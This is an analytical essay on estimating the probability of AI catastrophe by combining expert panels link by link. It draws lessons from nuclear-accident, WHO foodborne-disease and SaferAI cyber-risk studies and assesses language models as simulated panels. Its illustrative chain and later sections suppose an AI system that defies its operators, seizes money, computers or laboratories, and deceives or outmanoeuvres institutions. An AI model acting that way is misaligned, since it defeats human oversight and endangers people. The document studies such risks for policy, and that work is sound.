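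Separate figures are also easier to question than a pooled one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, and that the explanation has to come from the forecaster. (Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and thinks it extremely valuable, so he isn't objecting to numerical forecasts in general.) A minister can ask the superforecasters why they said 2.4% and the experts why they said 5%, but nobody can give the reasons for a figure that a formula produced and none of the forecasters believes.

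Reporting each group's figure separately doesn't make the figures more accurate. It leaves the weighting to readers, who may do it badly or just quote the number they prefer, as happened with the tournament. A group's median also doesn't show the spread within the group, so analysts should publish the individual answers too, anonymously if necessary.

A decision often doesn't depend on the pooled figure. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 1%. Both groups in the 2026 panel have medians above that, so the decision is the same whichever group is right. Pooling matters if the threshold is 4%, which lies between the two medians. In that case, the analysts should state what weight they gave each group and show the result under several pooling rules. Some of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration regarded their own forecasts as worryingly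 high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

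## How would several disciplines estimate one catastrophe link by link?

In link-by-link elicitation, specialists estimate only the steps, or links, that they study, and analysts use those estimates to calculate the overall probability of catastrophe. In studies that only publish separate figures for superforecasters and AI experts, each person still judges the whole route to catastrophe, including the parts outside their field.

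The procedure has six stages:

1. Specialists from all the relevant fields agree on a causal model, a diagram of the events that lead to the catastrophe. It includes alternative paths if there is more than one way to get there.
2. The analysts define each link so that someone who could see the future would be able to say whether it had happened.
3. They assign a panel to each link.
4. Each panel estimates the probability of its link on the assumption that all the earlier links have happened, and gives a range to show how unsure it is.
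5. A computer combines the ranges by simulation. It draws a value at random for each link, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to get a distribution for the whole path.
6. The panels see the result and can correct any definitions or estimates that produced something absurd.

Each panel can still use a Delphi process, the IDEA protocol or Cooke's weights to reach its answer.

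### The reactor-risk study

Nuclear engineers have worked in stages like these for decades, because there have been too few severe reactor accidents to estimate the risk by counting them. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150, estimated the risk at five American power plants. It updated a 1975 study that critics had faulted partly for how it handled uncertainty.

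The analysts followed an accident in order, estimating how often something would damage the reactor core, how the accident would develop, whether the containment building would hold, how much radioactive material would escape, and what harm it would do outside the plant. Expert panels supplied judgments on questions they couldn't settle with data. Separate U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission volumes list six issues for the in-vessel panel, which considered events inside the reactor, and eight for the panel on radioactive releases. One of the in-vessel issues was whether heat would burst a pipe before the reactor vessel gave way. Gorham, Murfin and Amos record eight more issues for the panel on how structures would respond. Hora and Iman (1989) explain that the method included choosing experts for diversity of opinion, after earlier criticism of how such studies used experts. For some questions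 about accident frequency, however, the project's own staff served as the panel.

The Commission published a first draft in February 1987. It received 55 sets of comments, about 800 pages in all, and reports from three review committees. It then changed the analysis substantially, put a second draft through more than a year of review, and advised people to stop using the results in the first. This is a warning that a structured estimate from several disciplines can be unreliable, but it also counts in the method's favour, because critics need to see a calculation to find its faults.

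The final version lists factors that such an analysis measures badly. Operators may take harmful actions that nobody anticipated, or improvise a rescue. Saboteurs may attack the plant. A single cause, such as poor maintenance, may disable several pieces of equipment at once. Most routes to an AI catastrophe involve someone or something acting deliberately, so they resemble sabotage more than equipment failure, and sabotage is the subject nuclear analysts can teach the least about.

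Five reactors will never have enough severe accidents to test the totals. The study was more useful for finding weak points in particular plants, and it supported a programme in which nearly every American operator planned a similar analysis of its own reactors.

### The accident-consequence study

A joint European and American project took the division of labour much further. The European Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission each had a computer program for calculating the consequences of a reactor accident. In earlier versions, the programs' developers had mostly supplied the uncertainty ranges themselves, even for subjects they didn't study. In 1991 the two commissions began replacing these with judgments from specialists. Goossens, Harper and colleagues (2000), in *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis*, list the panels:

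| Panel | Experts | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the radioactive plume through the air | 8 | 77 |
| Deposition on the ground | 8 | 87 |
| Behaviour of deposited material and resulting doses | 10 | 505 |
| Transfer to animals in the food chain | 9 | 80 |
| Transfer through soil and plants | 6 | 244 |
| Doses from material inside the body | 9 | 332 |
| Early health effects | 10 | 489 |
| Late health effects | 10 | 106 |

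(A ninth panel, on countermeasures, answered 111 questions for the European side alone.)

The organisers asked only about quantities that someone could measure in principle, so experts didn't need to believe in the programs' models or even know them. The programs contained many parameters with no direct physical meaning, and an expert who rejected the underlying model couldn't sensibly have estimated those. The dispersion panel instead estimated the concentration of material at set distances downwind, and the analysts worked backwards to find the parameters that would reproduce its answers.

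Goossens and Cooke describe the process in *Expert judgement elicitation on probabilistic accident consequence codes*. The organisers first tried the questions on other specialists in a dry run that included a "clairvoyance test" of whether the wording was clear. At a first meeting, each panel discussed the questions and received training in probability. The experts then had six to ten weeks to prepare 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, using any method they liked, and to write down their reasons. Most panels met again to compare approaches without revealing numbers. Each expert then gave final answers in a private interview with a specialist in probability and a specialist in the subject.

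The ranges depended heavily on the available evidence. Specialists in deposited material had measurements from the Chernobyl accident and gave fairly narrow ranges. For resuspension (material returning to the air from the ground), the panel's combined 95th percentile was more than 10,000 times its 5th. The late-health panel largely agreed on its median estimates of cancer risk, but nearly all its members had used the same data on Japanese atomic bomb survivors, so their agreement was not much stronger evidence than one careful reading of those data.

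The organisers asked the eight panels 1,920 questions. They weighted the experts equally to keep every modelling approach in the result, which made the combined ranges wide. Analysts of the European program tested 376 of its parameters in separate parts of the model and found that only 186 mattered enough to include in the overall analysis. For AI, a rough trial calculation could likewise show which links are worth an expensive panel before anyone recruits one.

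### The foodborne-disease studies

The World Health Organization (WHO) has twice used a shorter chain to estimate how much illness contaminated food causes. It needed experts because most of the microbes involved also spread through water, animals or other people, and few countries have measured how much each route contributes.

The first study, *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* (Hald, Aspinall and colleagues, 2016), used 19 panels, one for each hazard, with 6 to 15 members each. The organisers approached 299 people and got usable answers from 72. Lack of time was the main reason people dropped out after enrolling. WHO did not pay the experts, whereas the nuclear project did. For each hazard, the experts estimated the share of cases that came from each route. The analysts drew 10,000 random values for every share, scaled each set to add up to 100%,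 and multiplied the results by estimates of the total disease burden. For *Campylobacter*, a common cause of diarrhoea, the median share from food in one group of European countries was 76%, with a 95% interval of 44% to 93%.

WHO used Cooke's classical model, which scores experts on seed questions. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, found that only four of the 72 experts had accuracy scores above 0.05, far fewer than usual even for this method. They suggest that remote interviews and hastily trained interviewers were to blame. When the experts' answers were combined, almost every panel scored above 0.05. These scores cover only the seed questions, and Aspinall and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can validate the answers about transmission until someone observes the true shares.

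The second study, *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways* (Pires, Mughini-Gras and colleagues, August 2026), collected 1,463 assessments from 146 experts, covering 29 hazards in 17 parts of the world. Where fewer than four experts were available for a hazard in a region, the analysts borrowed judgments from other regions.

In this study, task forces of specialists reviewed the results for estimates that contradicted known biology, and experts with outlying answers had to explain them and could revise them. The elicited figures for the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* were inconsistent with its life cycle, so WHO used older figures, which also came from expert elicitation, including the 2016 study. This kind of review catches mistakes, but it also lets reviewers push the answer towards what they already believe. Publishing the figures from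 before and after the review would show how much they had changed.

For 25 hazards with published national estimates, the new figures generally ranked the sources in a similar order. This is weak confirmation, because the organisers had given the experts a summary of those estimates to read beforehand. Compared with the 2016 study, food's share rose in 148 combinations of hazard and region and fell in 120. Pires and colleagues attribute the changes to factors such as better sanitation and different farming practices. But the panel had also changed, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the new panel from the effects of those factors.

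These judgments now have a large effect on official statistics. CIDRAP's *WHO attributes 866 million yearly illnesses, 1.5 million deaths around the world* reports that lead accounts for 31% of the deaths, which would be about 465,000 a year. The expert panels estimated food's share of lead exposure, and their averages ranged from 7% to 59% across the regions. If those shares were double the true values, the total would be about 230,000 deaths a year too high. The US national estimates for 2019 also rely on elicited shares. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* says the norovirus estimate has a very wide interval because the experts disagreed so much.

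The foodborne studies had a big advantage over any study of extinction because people do get ill from food. The studies could base the total number of cases on surveillance data, so the experts only had to divide up that total.

### An illustrative chain for AI

A link-by-link study of AI would need to cover several paths. The table shows one, with invented probabilities:

| Link | Panel | Probability, given the earlier links | Running product |
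|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, an AI system can carry out year-long projects in biology, engineering and computer security without help | Machine-learning researchers, chip specialists, economists | 0.8 | 80% |
| Such a system defies its operators and tries to take control of money, computers or laboratories | AI safety researchers | 0.5 | 40% |
| Companies and governments fail to stop it within a month | Security engineers, political scientists | 0.4 | 16% |
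| It causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity within five years | Virologists, power-grid engineers, military analysts | 0.3 | 4.8% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Epidemiologists, agricultural scientists, demographers | 0.1 | 0.48% |

The total is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.48%

The same chain gives a 4.8% chance of losing a tenth of humanity and a 0.48% chance of extinction, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on the threshold. They can also see which link they disagree with and change only that one. For example, someone who thinks survivors would be much harder to wipe out can change the last figure to 0.01, which cuts the chance of extinction to 0.048%.

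Other paths need their own chains, such as one where a terrorist group uses an obedient AI system to design a disease. If that path had a probability of 0.3%, the probability of at least one of the two paths occurring would be between 0.48% and 0.78%, depending on how much they overlap.

Suppose each panel gives equal weight to two values instead of naming one figure, with the same average as before: 0.7 and 0.9 for capability, 0.2 and 0.8 for defiance, 0.1 and 0.7 for failure to stop it, 0.1 and 0.5 for mass death, and 0.01 and 0.19 for extinction. If the panels' errors are unrelated, the 32 possible products run from 0.0014% to 4.8%, a spread that the simple product hides. Their mean is still 0.48%, but their median is about 0.08%, less than a fifth of the mean. The mean is the right choice for a single overall probability, because it includes the chance that several links are much more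 likely than they seem.

### Dependence between links

Multiplying is only correct if each panel really has taken the earlier links as given. Suppose that a path has three links and nobody knows which of two worlds we live in. In one world, advanced AI is hard to control and each link has a probability of 0.9. In the other, it is easy to control and each has a probability of 0.1. The two worlds are equally likely, so a panel that considers its own link in isolation will answer 0.5. Multiplying the three answers gives

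0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

but the true joint probability is

½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 36.5%

which is almost three times as high. The links tend to happen together because they share a cause.

The panels would have reached the right result if each had conditioned its estimate on the earlier links. If the first link has happened, the odds are 9 to 1 that we live in the dangerous world, so the second has a probability of 82%. If the second has happened too, the odds are 81 to 1, and the last link has a probability of about 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives 36.5%. But to condition its estimate correctly, a panel of virologists would have to work out what an AI system's earlier defiance implies about its abilities. That question is outside their field, so they will probably estimate their own link as if nothing had happened before it.

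The same mistake could affect the illustrative chain. If all five panels' low values belong to one world and all their high values to another, the average of the two products is 2.4%, five times the original total, even though each panel's average is unchanged.

Dependence can also make the total too high. Suppose there are only two links, and whatever makes one likely makes the other unlikely. Their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 in one world, and 0.1 and 0.9 in another that is equally likely. Multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the true figure is 9%. An AI disaster that frightened governments into action might have this effect, as some forecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel argued.

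The best remedy is to describe the worlds and ask every panel for a separate answer for each one. The analysts then multiply the panels' answers within each world and average the products, weighting each by the probability of its world. The Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress could serve as worlds, though someone would still have to estimate how likely each one is.

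Analysts can also ask experts about dependence directly, as they did in the joint European and American study. One way is to ask an expert to suppose that one quantity is above their median estimate, and then to give the probability that a second quantity is also above their median estimate for it. An answer of 50% means no connection, and 90% means a strong one. This works when one person understands both quantities. A link in computer security and a link in virology would belong to different panels, so the study would need joint sessions to estimate the dependence between them. It should also publish the total probability under both weak and strong dependence.

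### Do long chains push the estimate down?

If experts avoid extreme answers, an analyst can make any catastrophe look unlikely by dividing it into enough links. Ten links that each have a true probability of 0.99 multiply to 90%, but if experts write 0.9 for each, the product falls to 35%.

People who doubt AI catastrophe treat the length of the chain alone as an argument against it. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a common objection that such predictions are "just a bit abstract and a bit conjunctive", meaning that they need many things to be true at once. The length of the chain also gives people who worry about catastrophe a reason to doubt a low estimate of it.

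Splitting an event into more steps doesn't change its probability, because each step becomes more likely once the previous one has happened. A study can check whether its experts have allowed for this by asking a separate panel about several links together. In the illustrative chain, mass death and extinction have a joint probability of 3%, given the earlier links. If another panel put that joint probability at 10%, at least one of the estimates would be wrong, and the analysts would know which links to re-examine. They should also use few links, and split one only when different people know about its parts.

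Leaving out paths to catastrophe also lowers the total estimate. A detailed chain for one path can look like a thorough estimate of the whole risk when it covers only a fraction of that risk.

### Would the panels picture the same AI?

Machine-learning researchers might put the probability of a system that can do a good scientist's job at 0.8, while the security engineers imagine today's chatbots and the virologists imagine something far cleverer than any human. Multiplying their answers would then not give the probability of any single scenario.

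The nuclear project avoided this by fixing the conditions. It told the deposition panel the size of the particles, the type of surface, and the amount and duration of the rain. It also ran the European program on three specified releases of radioactive material, ranging from a trivial release to one containing half of the reactor's caesium. An AI study could similarly specify what tasks the system can do, how fast it works, how many copies exist, and what equipment they can reach. With three such systems of increasing ability, five links would need at most 15 sets of answers, far fewer than the 505 questions one nuclear panel answered.

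This can prevent careless misunderstandings but not ignorance. Everyone on the deposition panel knew what iodine was, but nobody has observed an AI system with the listed abilities, so people can read the same list and still disagree about what such a system would do. WHO's reviewers could reject the *Toxoplasma* estimates because biologists know how the parasite lives. No reviewer knows as much about a future AI system, so absurd answers would be harder to spot.

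### Who decides which paths exist?

Whoever draws the diagram can determine much of the result before the panels meet. WHO's task forces decided which routes of infection were possible for each hazard, but they also gave experts an "Other" column in case they disagreed. For the dysentery bacterium *Shigella* in one group of European countries, the median for "Other" was zero, but its 95% interval reached 55%. This suggests that at least one influential expert believed the designers had missed a major route.

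An AI study should also have an "Other" path and let experts redraw the diagram before estimating. Some experts may reject every version. When Open Philanthropy asked AI safety researchers to estimate the links in one published chain, a few were reluctant to accept how it divided the problem, and the model shows no total for them. Analysts can then build two or three rival diagrams and publish the result of each. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did something similar when it reported its earthquake results separately for two competing sets of estimates of earthquake frequency.

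No discipline studies the paths grouped under "Other". If the modelled path came to 0.48% and the experts assigned another 2% to paths that nobody had described, about four-fifths of the total would be the kind of unsupported guess that the procedure was meant to replace. The total would be no more credible than a survey answer, although the study could at least show how little of it rested on specialist knowledge.

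### A system too capable for the social links

Political scientists know how governments respond to ordinary crises, but that knowledge may be worthless if an AI system is so much more capable than people that it can deceive or outmanoeuvre any institution. On this view, asking a panel whether regulators would act in time is of little use, because such a system could defeat even a prompt response.

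The model can include this possibility as a branch. In the illustrative chain, the three links that follow the system's defiance have a joint probability of 1.2%. Suppose that there is a 5% chance that the system is so capable that this rises to 90%. The total becomes

0.8 × 0.5 × (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.012) ≈ 2.3%

which is almost five times as high, and the new branch accounts for about 80% of it. The most important number in the study is then the 5%, which only people who study AI could estimate, and they have never seen such a system either. For anyone who would make it 50%, careful work on the other links hardly matters.

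The specialists are still partly relevant on that branch, because intelligence doesn't remove every physical limit. A virologist can say how long an infection takes to show symptoms, and an engineer can say how long a factory takes to build, regardless of who is in charge. Their panels should therefore estimate what would remain difficult for an attacker that made no mistakes, as well as what they expect from an ordinary one.

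## How far has link-by-link elicitation been carried out for AI?

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has used link-by-link elicitation to study AI-assisted cyberattacks. It began with a single link. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group with an AI system of a given ability would be to produce working malware for an attack on a large company.

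The researchers described the AI system's ability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. They picked five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest the AI system could reliably solve. The researchers told them the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

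### Two groups, two answers

The researchers invited 20 experts, and nine attended a two-hour online workshop. Two left halfway through, and the researchers discarded the answers of two others who had misread the question. The published estimates therefore come from seven people for the two easiest puzzles and five for the other three.

The experts worked in two groups under the IDEA protocol, with 15 minutes for each puzzle, including five for discussion. These are the averages of the revised answers:

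| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues summarise this as a 30–35% chance of success with the AI systems of early 2025, and 40–65% with a system that could solve every task in Cybench. But on the hardest puzzle, Group A estimated that AI would add 47 percentage points to the baseline, 3.6 times Group B's estimate of 13.

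Group A settled on the argument that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a system that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B instead settled on the argument that real attacks are messier than puzzles, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a language model. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard the puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network.

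The researchers had put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups and mixed the public and private sectors in each, so group membership doesn't obviously explain the gap. With so few people, it could be chance. The first persuasive argument in each group may also have swayed the rest of the group, in which case a study with only one group would have published whichever answer it got with far too much confidence. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

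### From one link to a whole attack

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extended the approach to complete attacks. Analysts first choose a scenario, defined by a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. They then split its risk into four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

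The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps. The analysts estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from past incidents, and choose a relevant benchmark for each. Experts then estimate each factor at about five levels of performance on its benchmark. A simulation combines the experts' ranges into a distribution of annual damage.

Because this formula multiplies its factors, experts who each predict a modest effect can together imply a large one. Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 30%, the expected damage rises to $143 million, nearly three times as much.

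The analysts could model only a few of the 560 combinations of attacker, target and method that their categories allowed, and they favoured kinds of attack that had happened before. They acknowledge that this selection could miss new kinds of attack that only AI makes possible. For simplicity, they also gave routes they hadn't modelled zero probability of success, so their models have no equivalent of the "Other" column in the foodborne-disease study. Splitting an attack into finer steps makes this omission worse, because an expert judging a broad step can allow for routes that nobody has listed.

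To test whether expert reviewers check the baseline figures, the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one person, and an honest mistake may be harder to spot than a planted one.

Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI as well, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. The method would be much harder to apply to loss of control. The cyber experts adjust a known rate of attacks, but loss of control over AI has no pre-AI rate to start from.

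### What people estimated and what language models estimated

SaferAI applied the method to nine kinds of attack, ranging from e-mail fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). A human panel estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment.

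The reason was the workload. The ransomware model had ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert made 50 estimates. For each estimate, they answered the IDEA protocol's four questions and wrote down their reasons. Over two rounds, each expert had to give 400 numbers, even after the researchers had dropped any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine accepted. Murray and colleagues say in their methodology paper that one model can take up to a month of part-time work.

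The same nine cybersecurity experts estimated every factor, though some factors belong at least partly to other fields. A criminologist may know more about how many people take up a crime when it becomes easier, and an insurer may know more about what victims pay. Using one panel throughout lets the simulation take all its values from one expert at a time, which keeps that person's assumptions together and so reduces the problem of dependence between links. But it gives up the division of labour between fields that makes link-by-link elicitation attractive.

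The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. The answers also varied in quality. One expert's figure for a world with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of AI capability.

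The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as they arguably should if everyone has the same information. The correlation was 0.38 on average, but it ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.80 for another. Some experts therefore seem to have taken little account of how unusual their views were, and the simulation gave all nine equal weight.

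For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked all its estimates for plausibility.

### Results for the nine attacks

In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a system that could solve every task in the two benchmarks the researchers used. With the 2025 systems, expected damage rose the most in the model of amateur e-mail fraud. In some models, AI increased damage mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others mainly by making attacks more successful or more damaging.

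In the remaining two models, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The language model's stated reason was that current AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a less interesting cause. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and this lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution with the average

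(low + 4 × best guess + high) / 6

Suppose the baseline estimate of damage per attack has a low of $100,000, a best guess of $1 million and a high of $10 million. The average is $2.35 million. If the language model keeps the best guess but narrows the range to between $500,000 and $1.5 million, the average falls to $1 million. AI then seems to reduce damage by more than half, but nobody has given a reason why it would.

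The ransomware model for small businesses is the only one that both people and the language model estimated. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the language model's figures for quantities were up to 70% lower. The quantities are multiplied together, so halving three of them makes the total an eighth as large. People's estimate of the overall increase in damage was sometimes more than ten times the language model's. Eight of the nine totals rest on the language model's estimates, and in this one comparison its total was much lower than people's.

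Some of the study's assumptions raise its totals, such as that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Other choices lower them, such as not estimating rare but enormous losses separately. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which they offer as something specific for critics to correct.

The benchmarks will also need replacing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about a fifth of the Cybench puzzles, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half of them later that year. Once AI systems can solve every puzzle, the experts' answers will be the same for a system that barely manages it as for one that is far more capable. The far more capable systems would matter most in a study of extinction.

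### Can language models replace the panel?

If language models could stand in for specialists, a study with hundreds of links would become affordable. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used one language model to simulate panels of five invented experts, with another instance of the model summarising their arguments between rounds. They tested the panels in two very different ways.

The first test used the published success rates of various AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks, so the answers were known. The researchers hid one result, showed the panel the others, and asked it to predict the missing one. For the two most advanced models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The predictions were wrong by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points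 on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems.

These are good results, but the task was fairly easy. On two of the benchmarks, the panel could see the scores of at least 19 other systems, often including close relatives of the hidden one. When the researchers removed the names of the systems and the benchmark, the correlation on those two benchmarks fell below zero, so the panels were mostly using what they knew about particular AI systems. The test also used a single round of answers without feedback, so it could not show whether a simulated Delphi process helps. The panellists' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

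The second test compared the simulated panels with people on questions with no known answers. In the malware study, GPT-5.1's panel differed from Group A, one of the two human groups, by an average of 5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human groups differed by 16.6. In the ransomware study, the simulated panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but diverged from them on the number of attackers and attempts.

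Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ice-sheet study that Cooke and colleagues analysed. For a high-warming scenario, the human median for sea-level rise from melting ice by 2050 was 120 millimetres, compared with about 65 for both language models. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

The simulated panels gave surprisingly low estimates of ransom size compared with the human panel, because most of the simulated experts had misread the question. Their written reasoning showed that they had multiplied two figures from the briefing, a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, to get $165,000 instead of estimating the payment itself. When the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. A human panel would have needed weeks to answer again. But the researchers knew to check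 this question because they had the human answers, and they would have missed a misreading that happened to produce a similar number.

Agreement between a language model and a human panel doesn't show that either is accurate. GPT-5.1 agreed with Group A, but nobody knows whether Group A was right. Language models learn from what people have written, probably including the arguments that the experts rely on, so they may share the experts' mistakes. A good record of predicting benchmark scores doesn't show that a panel's risk estimates are accurate either, because the panel can still be bad at predicting what criminals will do with the systems that score well. Lorenz and Fritz treat their tests as conditions that any reliable estimator must meet, and say that none of them amounts to proof.

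A simulated panel is also less diverse than its five job titles suggest. In the ransomware study, estimates from different invented experts played by the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by only 0.5 after feedback. Estimates from the same invented expert played by different models still differed by 4.4 points after feedback. Five answers from one model are therefore closer to one opinion than to five independent ones, so a narrow spread among them is no reason for confidence in the estimate.

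### RAND's study of extinction

SaferAI measured harm in dollars, and none of its nine models includes a path to extinction. In 2025, RAND researchers started with extinction and drew on knowledge of nuclear weapons, disease and climate to ask whether AI could use any of them to kill everyone. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more tangible concerns than AI doom.

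ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises the findings: extinction caused by AI is possible but would be extremely difficult to bring about, nuclear war and climate change are unlikely routes to it, and pandemics are a bigger threat. Vermeer still favours stronger safety measures, but not an end to AI research.

Much of the difficulty of causing extinction comes from the threshold. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. In a world of 8 billion people, a disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave 800,000 alive, 160 times that limit. To get below it, the disease could leave no more than about six people alive in every 10 million. Catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity don't have to meet this threshold, so RAND's finding is much less reassuring about them.

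The study gave no overall probability, and findings of this kind can't supply one. They concern only the last links, where the attacker already exists and is trying to kill everyone. Suppose disease specialists agreed that such an attempt would succeed one time in 100. The probability of extinction would be 0.5% if the chance of an attempt were 50%, but 0.005% if the chance of an attempt were 0.5%. Knowing how diseases spread doesn't help anyone judge how likely an attempt is.

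Analysts also can't put a word like "unlikely" into a calculation, because one reader might take it to mean 10% and another 0.01%. They could combine the RAND specialists' work with estimates of the earlier links only if the specialists stated a probability for each route, assuming that a specified AI system attempts it.

### A software model of the whole chain

The project Modelling Transformative AI Risk built a model in 2023 that covers the whole chain. It is based on an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divided the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six propositions. Together, the propositions are roughly that people build AI systems that can plan and understand their strategic position, that some of those systems have goals their makers didn't intend, that these systems do great damage once in use, and that humanity never recovers control. Some of Open Philanthropy's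 reviewers were reluctant to accept this chain.

Users can enter their own probability for each proposition and see how the total changes, or see the results of using the reviewers' answers. The model separately represents each expert's uncertainty about what will happen and the variation between experts, one of whom may give a proposition 15% and another 80%. The builders wanted eventually to include several conflicting models of AI risk and treat each as a competing expert.

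They had seen this kind of tool work in a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off the Californian coast. Using a shared model, the participants focused their argument on specific assumptions, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. But the dispute was over policy, and people can agree on a policy without agreeing on any of the probabilities behind it.

The model also lets users combine the chain with an "outside view", which covers general reasons to distrust such predictions. One reason is that financial market prices don't seem to reflect an expectation that AI will transform the world soon. Participants in a workshop on the model wanted to raise the outside view's weight from its default so that it counted as much as the chain. The choice of weight can affect the result more than any single link. Suppose the chain gives 20% and the outside view gives 1%. Weighting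 them equally gives 10.5%, while giving the chain nine times as much weight gives 18.1%.

The same participants had trouble with the links themselves. One link requires AI to cause $1 trillion of damage on the way to taking over. This fits a violent attack, but not a takeover in which people willingly hand power to a system that appears to be on their side. Another link is that it is hard to build AI with the intended goals, which leaves open whether some developers succeed anyway and can use their systems for defence. Anyone estimating the later links has to average over these possibilities in their head, which splitting up the problem was supposed to make unnecessary.

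The software can accept a different expert's answer for each link, but the reviewers whose estimates it contains each judged the whole chain. In that respect, the exercise resembles a small survey with more questions. The reviewers included academic philosophers as well as AI safety researchers. One of the people involved suggested studying the later links through war games and risk assessments with experts in those subjects, which would be closer to the nuclear studies.

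### Which links have estimates from the right specialists?

The illustrative chain in the previous section had five links, each with its own panel. The table shows how much of that chain the projects described so far could cover.

| Link | Closest existing work | What a chain would still need |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable enough | AI researchers' dates for related milestones in the AI Impacts surveys | A probability for a precisely described system |
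| It defies its operators | Answers to Carlsmith's propositions from AI safety researchers and philosophers | Estimates from people who judged only this link |
| Companies and governments fail to stop it | Cybersecurity experts' estimates for human criminals | The same for an AI attacker, and political scientists' views on governments |
| A tenth of humanity dies | RAND's analysis of nuclear, biological and climate routes | Probabilities for each route |
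| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | RAND's finding that extinction would be extremely difficult | Probabilities from specialists in survival and recovery |

On the fourth link, Murray and colleagues also cite Luca Righetti, who estimated how much the risk of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled more science students to make dangerous viruses. His estimate covers a person misusing an obedient system, so it couldn't simply replace the figure for an AI system acting on its own.

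The third link has had the most careful elicitation, but SaferAI's experts, though from a relevant profession, were asked about ransomware. They know how businesses defend themselves against criminals who want money and must avoid arrest. An AI system trying to take control of laboratories or computers would have different aims and weaknesses, so the experts' 50 answers don't show what they would expect it to do.

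## Can experts' judgment be checked when the event is extinction?

Even if the right specialists estimated the probability of every step in the chain, nobody could check their final estimate. No one will be left to check it if AI causes extinction, and a safe century will hardly count against any forecaster, because nearly all of them thought that outcome most likely.

Suppose one person puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at 5% and another puts it at 0.4%. The probability of survival is then 95% on the first view and 99.6% on the second, so survival would favor the second view by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05. Someone who gives the two views equal credence today would give the second about 51% in 2100 if humanity survives. Treating each year as a separate test doesn't help, because the yearly chances of survival still multiply to 95% or 99.6%.

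### How many trials a small probability needs

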